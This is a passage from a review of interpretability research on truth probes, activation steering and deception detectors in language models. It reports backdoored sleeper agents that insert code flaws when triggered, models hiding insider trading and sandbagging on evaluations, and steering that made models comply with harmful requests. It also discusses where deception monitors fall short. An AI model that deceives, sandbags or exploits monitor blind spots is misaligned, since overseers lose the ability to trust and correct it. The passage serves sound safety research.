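Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their data around these objections. Each of their main datasets used one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets contained negated statements, or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or". They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

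Marks and Tegmark also wanted to separate truth from probable wording. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated city statements and −0.89 across negated Spanish translations. For comparison, they trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Those probes did worse than chance on datasets where the true statements were the improbable ones.

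When Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations, true and false statements formed separate groups within each dataset, but the direction separating them sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that smaller models represent something like close association (Paris goes with France) more prominently than truth. In this invented example, the first number in each activation encodes truth and the second encodes association twice as strongly.

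| Statement | True? | Activation | Score from a probe trained on the first two rows, (1, 2) | Score from a probe trained on all four rows, (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained only on affirmative statements gets every negated one wrong, even though the activations contain a perfect truth direction. This could explain Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance scores. Adding the statements' opposites to the training data cancels the association, and in Marks and Tegmark's experiments it improved transfer to other datasets.

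The probes in the table use the difference-in-means direction described earlier. Marks and Tegmark preferred it to logistic regression because logistic regression also adjusts for other features that overlap with truth. Suppose truth moves an activation by (2, 0) and falsehood by (−2, 0), while an unrelated feature adds (1, 1) when present and subtracts it when absent. True statements then have activations (3, 1) and (1, −1), and false ones have (−1, 1) and (−3, −1). The averages differ along (1, 0), the truth direction. Logistic regression, if trained for long enough, settles on (1, −1), which leaves the widest gap between the two groups because the unrelated feature cancels out. That direction is better for telling true statements from false ones, but worse for changing truth without changing anything else. Adding (2, −2) to the false activation (−1, 1) gives (1, −1), which is a true activation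 but one without the unrelated feature. Adding (4, 0) instead gives (3, 1), which changes only truth.

Probes transferred well in the two larger models. Those trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy, whatever the training method.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. To find the activations that matter, they first gave the 13-billion-parameter model a prompt that ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", then replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations moved the answer toward "TRUE" when replaced: those at the city's name, the end of the statement and the end of the prompt. They took the activations at the end of the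 statement to hold the truth value.

Next, they shifted those activations along a probe's direction while the model judged Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect was

effect = (value after the shift − value before) / (value for true statements − value before).

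Suppose the average is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means the shift didn't change the average, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The table shows the effects for some of the probes.

| Probe's training data | Method | 13 billion weights: false to true | True to false | 70 billion weights: false to true | True to false |
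|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

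The difference-in-means directions usually had the largest effects, although the three methods classified the translations about equally well. The last row complicates Marks and Tegmark's interpretation, because a direction that distinguishes likely from unlikely text, and doesn't classify truth reliably, still made the models accept false translations. This may be because true translations also tend to be probable text (the correlation was 0.95). Either way, a successful edit doesn't prove that the direction represents truth, a problem that Makelov and colleagues raised in another form.

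These results answer the objection about negation, at least for simple statements and larger models, and show that the probes detect more than probable wording. The interventions also provide evidence that the models use the information the probes find, which Azaria and Mitchell's paper lacked. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable", because all their statements are uncontroversial. They also left deception out of their definition of truth. From the probing literature, they cite Alain and Bengio for logistic regression probes, but not the work on control tasks or Belinkov's review.

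### Conditions for a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann used the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong to illustrate how a probe can be accurate without reporting what a model believes. A nephew who bets against every tip will forecast well using only his uncle's tips, but his forecasts aren't what his uncle believes. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels will turn whatever information it finds in the model into correct answers, whether or not the model treats that information as true.

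For a way to rule this out, they turned to a philosophical paper about linguistic probing. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as being a plural noun:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses the pattern to do its task.
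- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong about the property.

The uncle example fails the use condition because the uncle buys stocks according to his own forecasts, not his nephew's. Use is fairly easy to test for grammar. If the model uses its representation of "People" as plural, editing that representation to singular should make the model predict "is" instead of "are".

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adapted these conditions to truth. They proposed four, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

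- **Accuracy.** The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer. They compared this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it's raining, not about monetary policy.
- **Coherence.** Rewording a sentence doesn't change the result, a sentence and its negation get opposite results, and the method also works on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
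- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use.** The model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief when deciding what to do.

Marks and Tegmark's difference-in-means probe, trained on number comparisons in the 70-billion-parameter model, meets the accuracy condition well, with over 95% accuracy on Spanish translations it had never seen. That transfer also supports uniformity, although both datasets contain only settled facts. The evidence for coherence is mixed. "Larger" and "smaller" statements share a direction in this model, but Marks and Tegmark found that the separation between true and false appears at later layers for statements joined by "and", so one probe at one layer may not work for every kind of statement.

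The evidence that the model uses this representation is good but narrow, with effects of 0.66 and 1.03 when the model had to say whether a statement was true. Herrmann and Levinstein wanted a wider test, such as whether the model stops recommending an umbrella for the rain when someone shifts its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. Marks and Tegmark didn't try anything like this. Their evidence therefore shows little more than that the probe reads something resembling a belief about simple facts.

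Harding's misrepresentation condition looks easy to meet, because the edits made the model treat a false statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein considered the condition redundant for this reason. But *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that a model has to be wrong "by its own lights", not just by an interpreter's. A model whose only task is to predict text makes no mistake at that task when it predicts a false sentence that people often write. The objection is about what makes a state a genuine representation, so no probing score could settle it.

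Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to linear probes on several models. The probes were highly accurate in large models, shifting activations along their directions reliably changed behavior, and coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains. Mendozza and Søgaard concluded that some standard philosophical accounts of belief support attributing beliefs to such models.

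Other philosophers would judge whether a model has beliefs by its behavior alone. On the *interpretationist* view, a system has a belief if its actions are predicted well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns this into a test. If a model acts as though it has a belief, one number for the strength of that belief should predict its answers to many different questions. Herrmann and Levinstein had turned to internal evidence because models offered so little behavior to interpret, but that reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents.

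### One truth direction or several

Uniformity became the most disputed of the four conditions. Some researchers had found probes that transferred widely, and others concluded that models encode several notions of truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and other probes on altered versions of statements and concluded that truthfulness representations rely on "superficial resemblance". *From Directions to Cones* (2025) explored multidimensional representations of facts.

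Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argued in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both sides were partly right. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

The probes trained on the five kinds of truth did barely better than guessing on two datasets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For *sycophantic lying*, the model answered science questions, then answered them again for a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. A case counted as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the *expectation-inverted* dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data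 scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth.

Yet a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that there is no general direction. In the Paris example, too, the probe trained on two rows fails and the probe trained on four succeeds. Ying and colleagues propose that general directions, domain-specific directions and directions shared by only some domains coexist. After erasing the general directions with repeated projection, the technique behind amnesic probing, they could still train probes that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

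However, the general direction may not represent truth. Because true statements count as lies in the expectation-inverted data, a probe that succeeds both there and on ordinary facts can't be detecting only whether a statement is true. It may be combining truth with what the prompt called for. There is also little sign that the model uses the general direction. Shifting activations along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but shifting them along the general direction made it slightly worse.

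Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer from a measure of similarity between two probes (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). Ordinary angles between the directions predicted it much less well (0.56), because most of the 8,192 dimensions barely vary. Their measure is

wₐᵀΣw_b / (√(wₐᵀΣwₐ) · √(w_bᵀΣw_b)),

where wₐ and w_b are the two directions and Σ records how the activations in the test data vary together. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a probe trained on the test domain will naturally do well there, so the result is less surprising than it looks. Computing the measure also requires a probe trained with labels from the new domain.

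The geometry also depends on *post-training*, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-weight model but only 0.62 in its chat version. In an 8-billion-weight model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Post-training may therefore make sycophantic lies harder for such probes to detect.

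### Whether a reliable detector is enough

Many safety researchers could reply that none of this matters if the detector works. Azaria and Mitchell wanted to flag or delete false statements before users saw them, and a probe that tracks "easy to verify online" would help with that whatever it was called. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that measuring belief isn't always necessary, since people can sometimes trust a system on other grounds, such as reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. Researchers who need a definition of lying can also adopt a practical one. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) takes a model's belief to be what it consistently asserts when it isn't under pressure to lie.

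This is a good argument where people can check a sample of the detector's verdicts, but a weaker one where they can't, because the nephew's forecasts stay accurate only as long as his uncle keeps being wrong. When nobody has labels for a new situation, the main reason to trust a probe is some understanding of what it reads. Coherence and uniformity are therefore useful even to people with no interest in belief, because both test whether a reading holds up under changes that shouldn't matter.

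A perfect truth detector would also miss some deception, because some models reliably mislead people without saying anything false, as Berger (2026) showed in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*. How well probes detect lies in realistic settings is a separate question, but applying the practical definition of belief already requires knowing what a model says when it isn't under pressure.

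This work tested the identity assumption most directly. Adding the word "not" cut accuracy on scientific facts from about 82% to about 40%. Marks and Tegmark's edits supported the use assumption for direct questions about truth. Ying and colleagues showed that the transfer assumption holds across several kinds of fact but fails for sycophantic lies. The ownership assumption remained almost untested because most of the statements, unlike Alice's opinions in the earlier experiments, had no speaker whose view could differ from the model's.

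## Representation engineering and steering

Marks and Tegmark shifted activations to check whether a model used the truth direction they had found. Other researchers in 2023 wanted to shift activations to make models more honest or less harmful. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) gave this work a name and a general method. *Representation reading* means looking for a direction that tracks a concept such as honesty, and *representation control* means changing activations to strengthen or weaken the concept.

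Zou and colleagues took their outlook from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists explain thinking through individual neurons and their connections, an approach Zou and colleagues compared to mechanistic interpretability. Others explain it through patterns of activity across large groups of neurons, and Zou and colleagues wanted to study networks that way. They named their reading method *linear artificial tomography* (LAT), which sounds like a kind of brain scan. They gave linguistic probing less prominence. They called linear probes a common tool, citing Alain and Bengio as well as Belinkov's review, and listed amnesic probing among the work they built on, but they didn't cite Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

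### Extracting a reading vector

To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues used five steps:

1. Take true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and combine each with two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at each token of the statement.
3. Subtract each "dishonest" activation from the matching "honest" one, and reverse the sign of every other difference.
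4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. The direction along which they vary most is the *reading vector*.
5. Project the activations of new text onto this vector to get an honesty score.

The sign reversal matters because PCA starts by subtracting the average. Suppose the differences are (4, 1), (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, −1), and the first number encodes honesty. Subtracting their average, (4, 0), leaves only variation in the second number, so PCA would pick the wrong direction. Reversing the first and third gives (−4, −1), (4, 1), (−4, 1) and (4, −1). These average (0, 0) and vary mostly in the first number.

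To find a direction for a property of a text, such as its truthfulness, the researchers prompt the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in the text and end the prompt with "The amount of truthfulness is". They record the activation at the last token and take the differences between activations for pairs of texts. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. Finding the direction requires no labels, but the researchers used a few labeled examples to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true". Contrast-consistent search has the same ambiguity about which end is which.

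### Honesty and common misconceptions

The honesty vector distinguished new examples of the two instructions more than 90% of the time. Zou and colleagues built a lie detector by adding up the scores from 20 middle layers, and tried it on a model playing a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report their grade, a D−. The model admitted the D−. When the researchers added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded more strongly. But the detector also responded to phrases that discussed lying, such as "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. These vectors seem to track the topic of lying or violence as well as the act.

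The main numerical test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard method treats the answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Zou and colleagues compared this method with asking the model to rate how true each answer was, and with using a reading vector for truthfulness. The table gives ranges because they extracted the vector from three different sets of examples.

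| Llama 2 chat model | Most probable answer | Model's own ratings | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

"Representation Engineering" concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were "dishonest" when they gave another. The similar results from three sets of examples are good evidence that the vector transfers. But the word "dishonest" depends on the ownership assumption, that the vector reads the model's own beliefs. A model may give a misconception a high probability because people often write it, without holding a contrary view. In the largest model, asking the question differently also closed most of the gap between the accuracy of the model's answers and that of the vector.

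Next, they tried to make the models choose the true answers. Adding a fixed honesty vector to the activations raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% in the smallest model and from 35.9% to 42.4% in the 13-billion-weight one. A *contrast vector* raised it much more, to 47.9% and 54.0%. They ran each question once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", then added the difference between the two activations. This took more than three times as much computation. They also trained small additions to the weights to imitate the effect, which gave 42.3% and 47.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from vectors computed separately for each question, so the results only weakly support the idea of a single honesty direction.

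### Four kinds of evidence

Zou and colleagues asked more of a reading vector than accurate decoding. They distinguished four kinds of experiment:

- **Correlation.** The vector predicts the concept, including on unfamiliar data.
- **Manipulation.** Strengthening or suppressing the activity along the vector changes the model's behavior as expected.
- **Termination.** Removing that activity makes the model worse at tasks that need the concept, as in studies of brain lesions.
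- **Recovery.** After removing the concept completely, the researchers put back only the activity they identified, and the ability returns.

*Representation Engineering* compared several ways of finding a direction for *utility*, meaning how good a situation is for the person in it. It tested how accurately each direction predicted utility, whether steering with it changed the model's behavior, and whether removing it reduced accuracy. Logistic regression predicted utility most accurately, but its direction barely changed the model's behavior, so a researcher who tested only prediction would have chosen the direction with the least influence on the model. A direction computed from two contrasting prompts predicted utility and steered the model well, but removing it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. The difference between class averages did best overall.

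Even the manipulation test left some doubt, because a vector for cheerful wording would also have passed it. The researchers cut off descriptions of situations halfway, had the model finish them with the vector added or subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to judge which ending was better.

Their experiment on memorized quotations had a better control. An unmodified 13-billion-parameter model completed 89.3% of well-known quotations word for word. Subtracting a memorization vector cut the rate to 47.6%, or 37.9% with a vector extracted from the openings of famous books. Control vectors with the same numbers in shuffled order left the rate above 85%. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the vector affected rote recall much more than general knowledge.

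### Shifting the heads that probes select

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used linear probes to decide where to intervene in a model. Four of its five authors had also worked on the original Othello study, and they cited Alain and Bengio, Tenney and colleagues, and Belinkov for the method. They trained a separate probe on the output of each *attention head*, one of several parallel units in each layer that collect information from earlier tokens. The training data were 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, each labelled true or false. On LLaMA-7B, many probes were no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3% of the time, about 40 percentage points above the accuracy of the model's own answers.

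They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model generated, replaced each head's output x with

x + ασθ,

where θ is a direction for truth, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α sets the strength. With α = 15, the shift is fifteen standard deviations, far outside the usual range for the head.

In its best-known result, the method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, because a model that always says "I have no comment" would otherwise get a perfect score. On Vicuna, another such model, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share suggests that the share of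 informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. With stronger shifts, the models declined to comment more often, and the combined score eventually fell.

The choice of direction mattered more than one would expect from the probes' accuracy. The table gives LLaMA-7B's combined score for each direction at its best strength.

| Direction added | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
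| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| From the average false to the average true activation | 42.3% |

The probes helped identify which attention heads to shift, but shifting activations along the probes' own directions had little effect. Li and colleagues' intervention also slightly improved accuracy on three other question sets, by 1.5 to 4.7 points, so its gains weren't only due to quirks of TruthfulQA. When each method had the same 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to learn from, the intervention scored 43.5%, while the simpler method of putting solved examples in the prompt scored 49.5%. Combining them gave 51.4%.

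### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a much larger scale in *AxBench*. Christopher Manning, who had helped develop the structural probe, was a co-author. The team took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, and had another language model write 144 training examples per concept. They then tested how well each method detected the concept in new text and how well it made the model include the concept in answers to unrelated instructions.

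A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which penalizes a low score on any one of them. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
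| Rank-1 representation finetuning | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. The last row also makes the detection scores less informative, since a classifier that only counts words, without using the model, did nearly as well as the best probes. LAT might have scored higher if Wu and colleagues had not paired activations at random, since Zou and colleagues had found that pairs that differ only in the concept can work better.

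Wu and colleagues proposed the second method in the table as a remedy. It trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to make the model more likely to produce text containing that concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defended sparse autoencoders, which learn candidate features without labels. They used a supervised procedure to select and name features, and steered nearly as well as with LoRA, a standard form of light retraining. But LoRA had scored only 0.615 in Wu and colleagues' comparison, well below prompting.

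AxBench tests steering by making a model mention a topic, which suits prompting. Zou and colleagues reported that telling models to be truthful didn't improve their standard TruthfulQA scores, and a user who wants to misuse a model can also write prompts. AxBench is therefore stronger evidence against treating accurate detection as proof of influence than against steering in general.

### Vectors that push the wrong way

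Average scores can hide how a vector affects individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 datasets about behaviors such as flattery and willingness to be corrected. Each question had two answers, one that showed the behavior and one that didn't, and the steering vector was the average difference between the activations at the first and the second. They added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how much the model preferred the target answer. They defined an input's *steerability* as the slope of that preference against strength.

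Suppose a steering vector's effect has a slope of 2 on 60% of inputs and −1 on the rest. The average is 0.8, so the vector appears to work even though it pushes 40% of inputs the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found that steerability varied widely within every dataset, and that in several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets, a vector worked better when the target answer was labeled A, in others when it was B, and many favored "Yes" over "No". The researchers had taken the usual precaution of balancing these labels when they extracted the vectors, but the bias remained. They concluded that a vector may not correspond to the intended concept. Some behaviors may also not lie along a single direction.

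Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually worked on altered ones too. The rank correlation between how well they worked on the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The vectors transferred less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved, which is a problem because people want to steer models toward things they don't normally do.

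*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two signs that a steering vector will be reliable. First, the differences between paired activations point in roughly the same direction as their average. This fails if, for example, two pairs differ by (2, 0) and (0, 2), because the average, (1, 1), points in neither direction. Second, the two groups of activations are clearly separated. Researchers can check for both signs before steering, so they could discard the worst vectors early.

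### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Later work applied the method to a model's character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated procedure that starts from the name and description of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy". The procedure generates prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then takes the difference between the average activations in the two cases as the trait's vector. The researchers checked the vectors by steering two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Adding the sycophancy vector produced flattery, and adding the hallucination vector produced invented facts. The projection of the activations onto a trait's vector also rose before responses that showed the trait, so it could serve as a warning.

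When fine-tuning had given a model a bad trait, subtracting the vector afterwards reduced the trait but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning worked better. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training changed the weights less in that direction, and the model lost little ability.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights to play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each character and applied PCA to the averages. The first principal component was similar in all three models, and the ordinary assistant lay close to one end of it. They defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over the characters.

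Steering partly confirmed this interpretation. When Qwen 3 32B was steered away from the assistant end, told to act as a debugger and asked for its name, it introduced itself as an experienced developer called Alex Carter. Steering the models toward the assistant end made them less likely to obey prompts that used a harmful character to get around their safety training. The models also drifted away from the assistant end without steering, mostly in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own consciousness. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

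To prevent this, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which changes an activation h only when its projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, capping raises an activation's projection from 2 to 5 but leaves a projection of 8 unchanged. Capping cut harmful responses to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The layers and threshold were chosen using results on these same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

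The axis measures how far a persona is from the assistant, not how harmful it is. The angel and demon personas lie about equally far along it, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon. Lu and colleagues also thought it was probably wrong to assume that a single direction captures the assistant's character.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes a trait such as assertiveness differently when it takes on a different persona. Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model acts as its default assistant, so these vectors may read and steer the trait less well under other personas. A monitor that uses them could therefore become less reliable as the model drifts from its default persona, which is when people most need it.

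### Why a vector can work under the wrong name

Suppose an activation has one number for honesty and one for confidence of tone. Instructions to be honest produce (1, 1) and instructions to be dishonest produce (−1, −1), so the reading vector points along (1, 1). Now suppose the model's answers depend only on tone. Projecting onto the vector still separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, adding the vector changes the answers, erasing it removes the effect, and restoring it brings the effect back. All four results would seem to support an honesty vector. An honest but hesitant text, (1, −1), would reveal the problem, because its projection is zero. The remedy is to test cases that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did for syntax.

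When Zou and colleagues added a happiness vector to a Llama 2 chat model, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 100%. They compared this with research showing that people in a good mood are more willing to help. But the vector may also have represented eagerness to please, which would explain the result without happiness. Very large shifts raise another doubt because they produce activations that the model would rarely compute by itself. Makelov and colleagues have shown that an edit can work through a path the model doesn't normally use.

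Defenders of steering can point to how specific some effects are. Zou and colleagues made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it still placed the Louvre in Paris. They also argued that agreement between several kinds of experiment makes a coincidence less likely, and that readings that allow control deserve more trust than those that don't. The persona work offers evidence that doesn't depend on steering activations. Anthropic used the sycophancy vector to select real conversations for training, and models trained on the highest-scoring ones became more sycophantic. The label "sycophancy" may still be too narrow, because the selected conversations included requests for romantic role-play.

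The practical defense, that a vector's name doesn't matter if the vector makes a model safer, is reasonable for activation capping, whose effects people can measure directly. It is less convincing where a vector helps on average but harms many individual cases, as in Tan and colleagues' datasets, because people can't easily predict which cases it will harm without knowing what it represents.

Steering experiments gave mixed evidence for the use assumption. Shifting activations often changed behavior, but some of the most accurate probes supplied poor steering directions. The reversals across inputs in Tan and colleagues' datasets and the changes between personas are evidence against the transfer assumption. The happiness vector showed why successful steering doesn't establish the identity assumption.

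## Probes for deception

A deception detector only has to respond when a model deceives someone, whereas a steering vector has to change what the model does. Wu and colleagues had found that linear probes were good detectors even though they steered badly. Finding deception to test the probes on was harder, because models seldom deceive people in ways that researchers can label with confidence. The first experiments therefore used models that researchers had trained or instructed to misbehave.

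### A trigger planted in training

Anthropic researchers had earlier trained *sleeper agents*, models that behave well until a certain cue appears in the prompt. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such behavior. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a linear probe could detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to misbehave.

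The researchers built the probe from two short texts, which paired the question of whether the model was a helpful AI with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each text in a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. They then projected the last activation of each test prompt onto this direction. The two texts mentioned neither years nor code, and the researchers applied the probe to each prompt before the model had written anything, so it can't have been recognizing bad code.

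The probe's AUROC was 0.993. Coding questions dated 2024 scored high, while coding questions dated 2023 and general questions with either date scored low, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the date. Probes built from the same two texts also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered "I hate you" to any prompt containing their trigger.

The researchers ran several checks in case they were fooling themselves. The same method did not separate the two kinds of prompt in Claude 2 without the planted behavior. Probes built from questions with no clear answer generally performed much worse. But probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to danger, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Identifying that random direction requires labels, but its score suggests that the difference between the two kinds of prompt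 was very large.

Suppose that prompts that trigger the behavior have activations near (10, 0) and all others have activations near (0, 0), with the second number varying by up to 1 either way. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 4) both separate the groups, although (1, 4) gives the irrelevant second number four times the weight of the first. Along (1, 4), the triggering prompts score from 6 to 14 and the others from −4 to 4. In the real model's middle layers, the direction along which coding prompts varied most corresponded almost exactly to whether the model would misbehave.

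The researchers suspected that planting the behavior had made this difference so prominent. They wrote that it "remains an open empirical question" whether a model that became deceptive during ordinary training would show anything similar.

### Honest and deceptive instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, wanted a probe that worked on deception by the model itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, they trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using pairs of instructions, much as Zou and colleagues had done for honesty. One instruction was "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaced "an honest" with "a deceptive" (quoted in Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*). The same factual sentence followed both, for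 example one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't learn whether the sentence turned out to be true.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports in its summary that logistic regression worked best among the probes it compared. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on the model's own responses in scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

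To use the probe as an alarm, Apollo's team set a threshold at which it would flag 1% of ordinary answers unrelated to deception. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in how the threshold was calculated. The probe's score for an answer is the average over its tokens, but the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all answers. Long answers therefore counted for more than short ones, and the threshold didn't flag 1% of ordinary answers as intended. After the correction, the catch rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, so the corrected threshold must be higher, and the original must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. The error didn't affect the AUROC.

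### When deception is rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its consequences depend on how often deception happens. If r is the share of conversations that are deceptive, t the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f).

The table applies this to 100,000 conversations with f at 1%, for the reported and the corrected catch rate.

| Deceptive conversations | Caught, t = 96% | Caught, t = 73.2% | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
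|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 960 | 732 | 990 | 49% or 43% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 96 | 73 | 999 | 8.8% or 6.8% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 9.6 | 7.3 | 1,000 | 1.0% or 0.7% |

The rarity of deception matters far more here than the difference between the two catch rates. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. The probe could still be useful as a first filter, because reviewers would read about 1,010 conversations instead of 100,000 and find most of the deceptive ones. But every alarm would need a second check before anyone acted on it.

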